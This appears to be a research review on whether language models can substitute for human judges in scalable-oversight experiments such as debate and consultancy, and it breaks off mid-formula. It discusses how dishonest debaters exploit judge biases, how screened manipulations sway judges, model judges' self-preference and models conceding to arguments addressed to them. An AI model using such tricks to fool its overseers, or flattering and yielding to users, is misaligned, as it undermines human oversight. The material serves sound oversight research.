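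The ceiling can be low even when people have the same strengths and weaknesses. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, for an average accuracy of 70%. Two people will agree 82% of the time on the easy half and 50% of the time on the hard half. Their overall agreement is 66%, which is a kappa of only 0.19. They find the same questions hard, but they guess independently on those questions. If the judges of COVID-19 claims were like this, GPT-4o would already be above the ceiling, but if two of the judges had a kappa of 0.6 with each other, it would be a poor substitute for either.

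A model can exceed the ceiling if its verdicts vary less than a person's. In the same example, a model that got every easy question and 40% of the hard ones right would agree with a person 70% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.29. It would predict a person's verdict better than another person would, but it would make errors only on hard questions, while people occasionally get easy ones wrong too.

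People often disagree with each other on the tasks for which developers collect ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites human agreement rates of 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, both collections of judgments about which of two chatbot answers is better. A model that agreed with people 65% of the time would be about as good as a person on these tasks, but the same rate on a test of simple arithmetic would be very poor.

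People also contradict themselves. Feng and colleagues measured how often a judge's preference between two answers changes when the same answers appear in the opposite order. On the more complex tasks, people changed their preference for about a third of the pairs. The researchers treat this as a reason not to use human judgments as the standard of quality. But human judgments are by definition the standard for a stand-in, so it should reproduce this inconsistency too.

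The ceiling also depends on which people the experimenter keeps. Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 judges for their debates from the 68 who had done consultancy, favoring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges will probably agree with each other, and with a capable model, more than average people would. They may be the right comparison if careful people will do the supervising, but we can't learn from the results how hurried people would judge.

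To measure the ceiling, an experimenter needs at least two people to judge the same transcript. This roughly doubles the human work of validation, which may be why it is easy to leave out. Having the second person judge only a random part of the sample reduces the extra work.

### Model ratings of debate speeches

Some models do reach the human ceiling on a task related to judging debates. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each, on 76 controversial topics. Expert debaters had given 152 of them, and computer systems had produced the rest, sometimes by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

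The researchers took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches and measured their agreement with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. They then replaced one rater in each pair with a model and repeated the calculation. Of the 23 models tested, several matched the human level and Qwen2.5-72B exceeded it. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters consistently did worse.

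This is encouraging, but the speeches had no correct score. The result shows that models can judge the quality of a speech much as people do, but not whether false arguments that fool people also fool models.

The strong models also gave lower scores than people did, mainly to computer-generated speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human speeches an average of about 4, as the raters did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than the raters gave them. The strong models agreed with people about which speeches were better but exaggerated the differences.

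The ranking of the models depended on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa with people than Llama-3.1-70B because its scores were spread more like theirs. But Llama-3.1-70B did better on rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores.

The right measure depends on the experiment. A debate judge picks the better of two sides, so a stand-in that marks both sides down equally will still pick the same winner as a person would. A consultancy judge decides whether a single side is good enough, so a severe stand-in would reject more consultants than people do, including truthful ones, and rank correlation would not show this.

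### Stand-ins that make too few mistakes

Simulated participants can give more accurate answers than real people would. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had models play the participants in four classic experiments. Recent models reproduced the human findings in three of them, including Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. The fourth was about the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's guesses is often close to the truth even when individual guesses are far off. With some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the simulated participants' answers were much too accurate, a fault that Aher and colleagues call hyper-accuracy distortion.

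For an oversight experiment, the most damaging mismatch is probably a stand-in that has already learned the answer. The experiment is supposed to show what happens when a judge can't check the answer, and such a stand-in will make almost any procedure look safe. Describing the judge as a 45-year-old with no scientific training changes the model's instructions but doesn't remove what the model has learned about vaccines.

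Human-like errors can also disappear from one generation of models to the next. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Among the models before ChatGPT, larger ones gave more of these human-like wrong answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers kept them from writing out their reasoning.

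Anyone who had validated an earlier model on such problems and then switched to ChatGPT would have lost the human-like mistakes they had checked for. Going back to an old model isn't a simple solution, because it may make the same mistakes as people on trick questions but be unable to follow a long debate.

Some human errors come from saving effort. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with thirty people who edited summaries to suit a particular audience. They tested whether a system could learn an editor's preferences from the edits, using two learning methods. After a single round with GPT-4o as the editor, both methods beat a system that learned nothing. With people, only one method improved over the session, and the researchers doubted that result because the participants in that group seemed to have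 only cut sentences, not rewritten them.

When people edited summaries for an audience of children, their versions averaged 88 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. Sixty-four people finished the task, but the researchers removed 18 for going implausibly fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The 30 who remained were the more diligent participants, and they still worked much less thoroughly than the model. People who judge debates may also save effort, and a dishonest debater could hide a weak point in a passage they skim.

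### Small changes of wording

A stand-in may match people on a published test because its training text included the test, the results, or many similar items. This makes published psychology experiments an especially poor check, since the model can reproduce the human answers from memory but match people much less closely on a new question of the same kind.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with moral judgments. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's ratings of 464 short scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. For instance, campaigning to free *wrongfully* convicted prisoners became campaigning to free *rightfully* convicted ones. They then asked 374 people to rate either the original or the altered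 scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

The average human ratings correlated with those of all four models at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. Human ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. For the prisoners, the average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 3.86 to 3.81.

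Noise in the human data can't explain much of the drop. People disagreed more about the altered scenarios, which were often bizarre (one involves an elderly mosquito and an elevator). But nearly 190 people rated each version, so the averages are still accurate to within a few tenths of a point. The human averages for the altered scenarios were closer together, which lowers a correlation somewhat but doesn't reduce the difference in how far the ratings moved.

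One of the four models was Centaur, the Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. It scored 0.61 on the altered scenarios, no better than the original Llama's 0.64. Training on human responses had not made Centaur respond to the new meanings as people did, which is a reason for caution about using it as a debate judge.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize to text that looks similar rather than to text with a similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants. They tested only thirty items and four older models, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Stronger models may well detect that the prisoners are guilty. But the methodological point holds however well a particular model does, because a correlation of 0.99 on familiar items did not predict how these models would do on slightly different ones.

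The same check would work for oversight experiments. A researcher could change one detail in a story so that the other answer becomes correct, generate a new debate about the changed story, and show it to new human judges and to the stand-in. If the stand-in responds to the arguments as people do, its verdicts should change on roughly the same questions as theirs. A model that has memorized the published story will tend to give the old answer. The COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used came from a public collection with the correct labels attached, so memorization could explain some of their persona judges' extra accuracy.

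### Errors that models share

Errors that models share limit how much better a panel of different models can represent a group of people than a single model does. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a chance-corrected measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. They found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

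Geirhos and colleagues had found something similar in vision. The image-recognition programs they tested agreed with each other more than people did about which images were hard. In two of three experiments, the programs' agreement with people was close to chance. One program, CORnet-S, was designed to imitate the primate visual system and was reputed to be the best available model of it, but its errors were much like those of an ordinary program.

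If five models agree that a debater's argument is convincing, the experimenter may still have closer to one independent opinion than five. Agreement between models is easy to measure because it requires no human participants, but it does not replace comparing the models with people.

Shared errors can also distort an experiment when the same model plays the debaters and the judge, as GPT-4o did in the main comparison by Rahman and colleagues. A debater that believes a false claim will argue for it fluently, and a judge with the same belief will have no reason to object, though a person without it might notice the problem. The opposite can happen if the model knows the truth, because the judge may recognize it however well the other side argues.

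### Repeating the check

Validation takes a moderate number of human verdicts. When both judges are right about 70% of the time and kappa is near 0.24, the margin of error is about ±0.15 for 200 verdicts and ±0.07 for 1,000. Two hundred verdicts are enough to show that the model's errors are related to people's, but not enough to tell a kappa of 0.24 from one of 0.35. The experimenter needs more verdicts if each person gives several. Geirhos and colleagues warn that the original formula for kappa's margin of error is wrong, though many researchers still use it. They recommend simulating many pairs of independent judges with the observed accuracies to see how large a kappa arises by chance. They also advise showing each person the questions in a different random order, so that errors from fatigue don't all fall on the same items.

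A single kappa also doesn't show whether errors lean in one direction, such as siding with whoever speaks first, so this needs a separate check. It is also useful to report the model's error rate separately for debates that people judged correctly and those they judged incorrectly. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was wrong on about 23% of the verdicts that people got right and 47% of those they got wrong. The second figure matters more for finding situations where human oversight fails.

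A validation result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of material tested. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 differed in how well they matched human ratings of speeches. Schröder and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini both mostly ignored changes in wording, but reacted to different ones. Schröder's team advises researchers to record every prompt, model version and setting, and to validate again for each new application. Companies also update and withdraw their models, so an experimenter who begins a study with one version may have to finish it with another. An experimenter who keeps back some of the human-judged questions can repeat the check on the new version, as long as nobody publishes those questions in the meantime.

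A validation may not hold for new material, even if the model stays the same. Sternlicht and colleagues found that their best model judges ranked older speeches much as people did. They then had those judges rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five preferred them to the speeches by expert human debaters. People might agree, but no human raters had scored the new speeches, and the computer-generated speeches in the validation set came from GPT-2 and other systems of its time. The same problem arises in any oversight experiment that uses a stand-in to judge debaters more capable than the ones people have seen.

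Schröder and colleagues cite an earlier objection to this approach, which is that researchers who need human data to validate a stand-in could simply use the human data. That is true for a single experiment of modest size, but less true for someone who wants to try forty versions of a debate procedure and can afford human judges for two. The other thirty-eight results, however, depend on the assumption that the stand-in and people would still fail on the same questions, and a new procedure might change which questions each gets wrong.

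## Checking which human biases the stand-in shares

A bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as favoring the longer argument. Debaters can exploit a bias, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, doesn't detect it. If the stand-in lacks a human bias, the experiment will make a procedure look safer than it is. A stand-in with a bias that people lack may let debaters win with tricks that would fail on a person.

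To measure a bias in a debate, an experimenter gives an irrelevant feature to side A in some debates and to side B in others, then compares how often A wins:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[P(\text{A wins}\mid\text{feature on A}) - P(\text{A wins}\mid\text{feature on B})\big]$$

In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, people chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that side used a manipulative device and 50% of the time when the other side did. The shift due to the device is half the difference, about 8.5 points. A general preference for the first speaker largely cancels out because it raises both percentages. The stand-in should show a shift of similar size on the same debates, because a bias in the right direction but several times too strong will still mislead.

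### Biases that people and models share

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early direct comparisons of model and human biases. The researchers had models choose the better of two answers to a question, showing each pair in both orders. In some trials they added a false statistic, such as that 85% of people preferred one of the answers, or an irrelevant remark about one of the systems. They then ran four of the tests on 75 people, with 750 pairs for each bias.

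| Share of comparisons | Random choice | People | Vicuna | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the longer answer | 50% | 52% | 53% | 63% | 56% |
| Chose the same position in both orders (the more frequent position) | about 25% | 20% | 32% | 38% | 17% |
| Chose the answer with the false majority | 25% | 47% | 81% | 86% | 0% |
| Chose the answer with the irrelevant remark | 25% | 35% | 78% | 6% | 0% |

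These models are now out of date, and Koo and colleagues warned that their results would date quickly. They compared people only with Vicuna, a small open model, and concluded that models have human-like biases in a stronger form. GPT-4's results don't fit that conclusion, because people followed the false majority about half the time, ChatGPT nearly always and GPT-4 never. An experimenter who used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to predict whether people would follow a false majority would have got opposite answers from two models by the same company, neither of which matched people.

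GPT-4's zero is odd because a judge that ignored the statistic should still sometimes prefer the recommended answer on its merits. GPT-4 may have been avoiding that answer. Averaging GPT-4 with ChatGPT would give 43%, close to the human figure, even though ChatGPT almost always follows the crowd and GPT-4 never does.

The evidence for a bias towards longer answers is less clear than is often assumed. People in this comparison hardly favored longer answers. Liu and colleagues found a larger shift towards them, 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, which includes zero. Longer answers can also be better, in which case preferring them isn't a bias.

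Models' judgments seem to track length more closely than people's do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of a text's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. These ratings measured verbosity rather than preference, but they suggest that people respond to something besides length, perhaps repetition or padding. If so, a debater who learned to add words to please a model judge could gain less from doing so with a human judge.

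Trust in authority also biases both humans and models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines this bias as giving more credibility to authority figures' statements regardless of the evidence. It cites Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) as finding that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and model judges. According to *CARE* (2026), a study of how to combine scores from several model judges, such judges also over-reward citations, numbers and a confident tone.

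However, appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in the human conversations that Moore and colleagues analyzed. A reference at the end of an answer may work differently from an open appeal to an expert in the middle of an argument, so experimenters should test the kind of authority that debaters will use.

### Biases found mainly in models

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a model judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over other models' outputs. Koo and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 78% of comparisons and ChatGPT preferred its own in 58%, against 24% for random choice. Part of this preference may be accurate judgment, since GPT-4 probably did write better answers than most of its competitors. Koo and colleagues argue against that explanation because all the models scored nearly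 the same on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. But such a measure can easily miss differences in quality that a reader would notice.

Self-preference also doesn't appear in every setting. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) compared model and human ratings of AI-assisted reports on racial disparities in sentencing. The model judge showed no clear leniency towards model-written text. Its scores were 0.05 lower than people's overall. For the discussion of the data's limitations, it scored the reports 0.75, while people scored them 0.94.

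Self-preference could distort the comparison between debate and consultancy. If one model plays both debaters and the judge, any preference for its own style helps both sides equally. In consultancy there is only one adviser, so the same preference would make the judge agree with the consultant more often, whether or not the consultant is truthful. This pushes accuracy towards the 50% that a judge gets by always agreeing. Debate would then look better for a reason that doesn't apply to people. Using a different company's model as the judge should reduce the problem, though models from different companies can still write alike.

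Order effects are harder to classify as a human bias or a model bias. Some older models showed extreme order effects. In tests by Koo and colleagues, Falcon chose the first answer in both orders 74% of the time, and Alpaca chose the last answer 82% of the time. People showed no such pattern. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the two verdicts differed on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama-3-8B.

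The best models may now be more consistent than people. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, while people were inconsistent on about a third of complex ones. But a judge that guesses will also contradict itself when the order of the answers changes, so these figures mix bias with noise. Experimenters can separate the two by counting how often the judge picks the answer shown first in both orders, and how often it picks the one shown last in both. Noise should produce these two results about equally often. In the study by Koo and colleagues, GPT-4 picked the first answer both times in 17% of cases and the last in 6%, a difference of 11 points in favour of the first.

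People may be more sensitive to order in a debate than when comparing two short answers. Judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Gemma-3-4B had a larger gap, about 40 points, in Carro and colleagues' debates.

The human figure is less certain than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used four stories and kept the same side first throughout each one. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. The accuracies imply that the first speaker won about 63% of verdicts in one pair of stories and 59% in the other. An order effect would produce this result, but so would a stronger case for whichever suspect the first speaker accused. Settling the question would require generating new debates on the same story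 in both orders, because the rebuttals reply to earlier speeches and would not make sense if the existing speeches were swapped.

A common remedy for order effects is to show a model judge both orders and combine its verdicts. This is sensible for a supervisor but removes an effect that a stand-in may need to reproduce. Feng and colleagues found that panels of models, fine-tuned judges and judges that write their own scoring criteria could all be more consistent. An experimenter who uses these methods may end up with a judge much less sensitive to order than the people it represents. It's safer to show each person one randomly chosen order, do the same with the model, and compare how strongly each favours the first speaker.

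### Human tendencies a prompted model may lack

#### Mental load and fatigue

People become tired and distracted, while a model usually judges each debate in a fresh context. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce the effects of mental load. In the study, 1,648 people talked to a chatbot and then completed one of six decision tasks known to reveal a bias. Three tasks tested framing, in which the wording of the same options changes what people choose, and three tested status quo bias, a preference for the option already in place.

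Before making the choice, some people answered simple questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare performers whose fees and numbers of shows were defined in terms of each other, and remember the details. People found the second task harder, and it increased their bias in two of the three framing problems, but it had no clear effect on the third or on status quo bias.

Pilli and Nallur then gave models each participant's demographic details and conversation and asked them to make the choice. One prompt told the model to answer naturally, as a human participant. Another told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases. They measured each bias with Cohen's $h$, which compares the shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ who choose an option under two versions of a problem:

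$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

A value of 0 means the wording made no difference, and the maximum is about 3.14. The table gives the effect for four of the problems, first after a simple conversation and then after a complex one.

| Choice | People | GPT-4.1 told to answer naturally | GPT-4.1 told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue plan described by lives saved or lost | 0.21 → 0.73 | 1.25 → 2.30 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
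| Public transport, with or without an environmental appeal | 0.23 → 0.57 | 2.09 → 1.82 | 0.35 → 0.74 |
| Investment, with or without a status quo | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 2.77 → 2.76 |
| College job, with or without a status quo | 0.46 → 0.58 | 2.78 → 2.77 | 2.19 → 2.63 |

GPT-4.1 often showed the same biases as people, but far too strongly. In the college job problem, the human effect after a simple conversation was about as large as a change from 50% to 72%, while GPT-4.1's was closer to a change from 1% to 99%. This may be partly because Pilli and Nallur made the models' outputs deterministic, so a model that only slightly favoured an option could choose it nearly every time. Sampling several answers, or reading the probabilities the model assigns to the options, would show how strongly it favoured one.

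The effect of mental load was harder to reproduce. When told to answer naturally, GPT-4.1 became more biased after the complex conversation in the rescue problem, as people did, but slightly less biased in the transport problem. It also became less biased in two problems where people showed no clear change. When told to be biased, it matched the human result in the transport problem but showed a very strong bias in the investment problem, where people had none.

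According to the abstract, the predictions reproduced the human interaction between load and bias, which is more favorable than these results. The highest correlation between the human and model changes was 0.77, but it came from only six problems and was not statistically significant. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1. With the natural prompt, it correctly predicted whether people would show a bias in 5 of 12 tests, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1.

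The models also made little use of what the participants had said. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, prediction accuracy hardly changed. So giving a model a real person's transcript doesn't guarantee that it will simulate that person.

Fatigue is also distinct from mental load, and Pilli and Nallur say their measures may have missed it. Feng and colleagues timed twenty graduate-level researchers, who took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers of clearly different quality and 10.4 minutes when the answers were similar. At that rate, thirty of the harder comparisons would take more than five hours. When a model judges each comparison in a fresh context, its thirtieth verdict is no different from its first, and telling it to act tired would mostly show its assumptions about how tired people behave. It would be better to record when in a session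 each human verdict came and check whether errors increase over time.

#### Deferring to a machine

Human overseers may simply accept what an AI system says, particularly when they believe it knows more than they do. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This encouraging early result seemed to show that people could get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest that this tendency to defer to the model helps explain the result.

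Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and proposed that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. This can beat both without any skill at checking the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, and the model is right on a share $m$ of them, independently of what the person knows. The team's advantage over the model is

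$$k + (1-k)m - m = k(1-m)$$

With $k = 0.2$ and $m = 0.7$, the team scores 76%, six points more than the model alone. If the model scores 95%, the advantage falls to one point. The strategy helps least with very capable systems, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for.

On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse than people who exchanged one or none. This fits the proposed strategy, but people may also have talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy likely contributed to the result.

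A stand-in might well not show the same benefit. The strategy depends on the person knowing things the model doesn't, and a weaker language model judge will probably know few facts that the stronger one lacks. If an experiment with that judge found no benefit, it would be a poor prediction of Bowman's human result, though perhaps a better guide to a future in which people know little that the AI system doesn't.

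The stand-in also has to defer about as often as people do. An experiment described in an earlier version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides human figures for this. The researchers gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

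People ended up right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's original answer, which was right 75% of the time. When the model was wrong, they still reached the right answer in 72 of 192 cases. Together, these figures imply that people gave the model's answer about 82% of the time when it was right and 62% when it was wrong. A stand-in that always deferred to the model would score higher than people but would never catch an error. Experimenters should therefore compare how often the stand-in and people accept right and wrong answers, as well as their overall accuracy.

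Twenty of those 72 successes needed little oversight because GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation. In forty, people drew contradictions out of it or pieced the answer together from its replies. A simulated judge would also have to question the model this way, which it can't do if it only reads a finished transcript.

The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 one of a participant's conversations, told it to imitate the person's questioning strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions. GPT-3.5 scored 75% by itself, and none of the participants' conversations raised this by ten points, though one raised it to 84.9%. This tested whether the strategies were useful, not whether the imitation resembled the person. For a stand-in, it would be more important to compare the simulated and real participants' answers to the same questions.

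#### Defending a first answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. In the main experiment of the 2026 paper, people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. They defended the system's answers, so deference and confirmation bias can work together when someone accepts an answer from the system and then looks for support for it.

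People held less firmly to their own first guesses in the experiment with GPT-3.5. Their average confidence in the model's answer rose from 53% before the model gave it to 81% at the end. Most of them knew little about these subjects, and people with strong opinions about a question would probably give up their first answer less easily.

A model that gives only one verdict has no earlier answer to defend. An experimenter can ask for an answer before the debate and leave it in the context, which puts the model in the same situation as a person who has committed to a view. The model may still stick to its answer less than people do. It could also stick to it more, as GPT-4.1's extreme preference for the status quo in the college job problem shows.

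Recchia and colleagues also tried showing people the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not clearly improve overall accuracy, but it helped on questions where the model was wrong, and it reduced how far people moved towards the model's answer. A stand-in that never deferred to the model would gain nothing from this change, so an experimenter who tested the change only on models could discard a useful protection for people.

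### What model screening can miss

Liu and colleagues screened their debates with six models before showing them to 369 people. The manipulations targeted four biases: anchoring (giving too much weight to early information), verbosity, fallacy oversight (missing faulty logic) and a preference for jargon. Across all four, people's verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

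The study can't show which biases were responsible. The estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence against any of them, because each estimate had a margin of error of about eleven points. Reliably detecting an 8.6-point shift for each bias would take roughly four times as many people. The result supports the general claim that presentation sways people, but not that people share any particular one of these biases with models.

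People may also be less swayed by manipulation when they notice it. Only 30% of people who saw a manipulated debate could say which side was using a device, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. The researchers asked about this after the verdict, so some people may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it. Asking a stand-in the same questions would still be useful, because one that identifies the side using a device far more often than people do may resist devices that work on them.

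A larger gap is that people saw only the debates that passed the screening, meaning those that moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away. The study therefore can't show how many of the rejected versions would have swayed people, and its published result is consistent with the screen being either useless or excellent at finding debates that do. It would be useless if the rejected debates would also have moved people's verdicts by 8.6 points, and excellent if they would not have moved them at all.

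Passing the screen is also weak evidence that a manipulation works on models. Suppose a manipulation has no effect, but noise gives each of the six models a 5% chance of switching towards the manipulated side and a 5% chance of switching away. The debate would still pass about one time in five ($0.95^6 - 0.90^6 \approx 0.20$), and each regenerated version would be another chance to pass.

Showing people a random sample of the rejected debates would reveal how much the screen misses. Without that sample, model screening is a reasonable way to find some manipulations that work on people, but it can't show that a procedure is safe from the rest.

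## Whether the stand-in is persuaded as people are

Debate is supposed to work because true arguments persuade judges more than false ones do. An experiment with a stand-in can test this only if the same arguments persuade the stand-in and people. If the stand-in responds to different features of an argument than people do, the experiment tests a different premise, even when the stand-in's verdicts are as accurate as people's.

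Comparing a model's verdicts with people's doesn't show whether arguments persuade them in the same way, because a verdict records a judge's final view but not how much the argument changed it. Suppose a person thinks a true claim is 30% likely, reads a debate and ends at 60%, while a model reads the same debate and goes from 90% to 92%. Both give the right verdict, but the debate raised the person's estimate by 30 points and the model's by only 2.

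Persuadability covers how often a judge changes its mind, which arguments change it, and how its belief moves over several turns. A stand-in can match people on one of these and differ from them on the others. Which arguments persuade the judge matters most when an experiment compares honest debaters with dishonest ones. When an experiment varies the number of rounds, how the judge's belief moves between turns also matters.

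### Replies that changed someone's view

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared eight models with people who had said publicly what changed their minds. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark a reply that changes their view with a delta symbol. The researchers took 2,262 posts on which at least one direct reply had received a delta and paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. Each model played the poster, read one reply at a time and decided whether it had changed the poster's view.

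Kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, chance agreement is 50% for any model, and the formula simplifies to

$$\kappa = 1 - 2 \times \text{error rate}$$

So GPT-5.5 was wrong about 41% of the replies and GPT-4o-mini about 46%, when tossing a coin would be wrong about 50%.

The models had similar error rates but differed greatly in how often they changed their answers. The percentages in this table are calculated from the published shares of each type of error.

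| | Accepted, all replies | Accepted, successful replies | Accepted, unsuccessful replies | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33% | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50% | 57% | 44% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |

MiniMax accepted half of the replies, as the posters had, but it was only slightly better than chance at identifying which ones the posters had accepted. Its acceptance rate alone would have made it look like an excellent stand-in.

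That rate also depends heavily on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini's rate fell from 80% to 20%, while its error rate hardly changed (45.6% as the poster, 46.8% as an observer). They suggest that a model playing the poster tends to give in to an argument addressed to it, as models often do with users. If so, a model judge may concede more readily to a consultant it is talking to than to debaters whose transcript it reads, which would distort a comparison between consultancy and debate.

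#### What moved the posters and the models

To find out which features mattered, the researchers fitted one regression to the posters' decisions and another to the models'. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature was associated with more changed views, after accounting for the other features.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
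| Uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 | 1.05 |

People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to novelty. Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used different vocabulary from their post, while models were less likely to. The measure counts words rather than ideas, but the difference is still worrying for debate, because an honest debater often wins by bringing up a passage that the other side left out. A judge that prefers familiar material may give that passage too little weight.

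The other contrasts are weaker. According to the paper's abstract, models favor formatting more than people do, but the two odds ratios are almost the same. The models' result was statistically significant and the posters' just missed significance, which is unsurprising because the models' regression pools eight times as many judgments. Assertive language had a clear effect only on the posters, but the odds ratios, 1.07 for posters and 1.01 for models, are also close.

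Models also seemed less responsive to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed the view of 42% of posters and, on average, 24% of models. Only around 60 replies, about 1% of the total, were of this type, so the human figure could be off by 12 points in either direction.

The evidence on credibility is mixed. In the ChangeMyView study, replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of models, and adding credibility to another strategy was associated with more success for both. But Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, and the same pattern appeared in 750 conversations from an earlier study. The ChangeMyView study counted references to authoritative sources, while Moore's team mostly counted speakers' claims about their own credibility. People may welcome a good source but distrust someone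 who boasts of expertise.

#### Who posts on ChangeMyView

The posters are unusual because they had asked strangers to argue with them. The study also leaves out posters whom no direct reply persuaded. This selection and the pairing of replies fixed the human acceptance rate at 50%, so the study can't show whether models in general are more or less persuadable than people.

A missing delta is also weak evidence that a reply failed. The reply may have started an exchange that persuaded the poster later, or the poster may never have read it. A delta can mean anything from a small concession to a complete change of mind. Such errors lower kappa for both models and people trying to predict deltas.

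Judging how low a kappa of 0.178 is requires knowing how closely people agree with each other about the same replies, and these data can't show that because only one poster reacted to each reply. The models knew nothing about the poster beyond the post, which would have made the task hard for a human stranger too. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, and Chen and colleagues infer that models share a way of judging arguments. But human strangers might also agree with each other more than with the poster. Having several people judge the same replies would show which explanation is right.

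Even if the models had matched the forum's posters perfectly, the study couldn't answer the main question, which is whether true replies were more persuasive than false ones to either group. Most of the posts defended values or policies, and none came with a correct answer. Agreement between the models and the posters was about the same for posts that made factual claims as for the rest, so restricting the comparison to those posts would probably not have raised it much.

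### Belief over several turns

A single reply can't show how belief moves during a conversation. Moore and colleagues recorded this with a platform called PersuasionTrace, on which GPT-5 tried to persuade people of a proposition, usually over four turns. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. GPT-5 argued against whichever side the person leaned towards. The total shift is

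$$\Delta = s\,(b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

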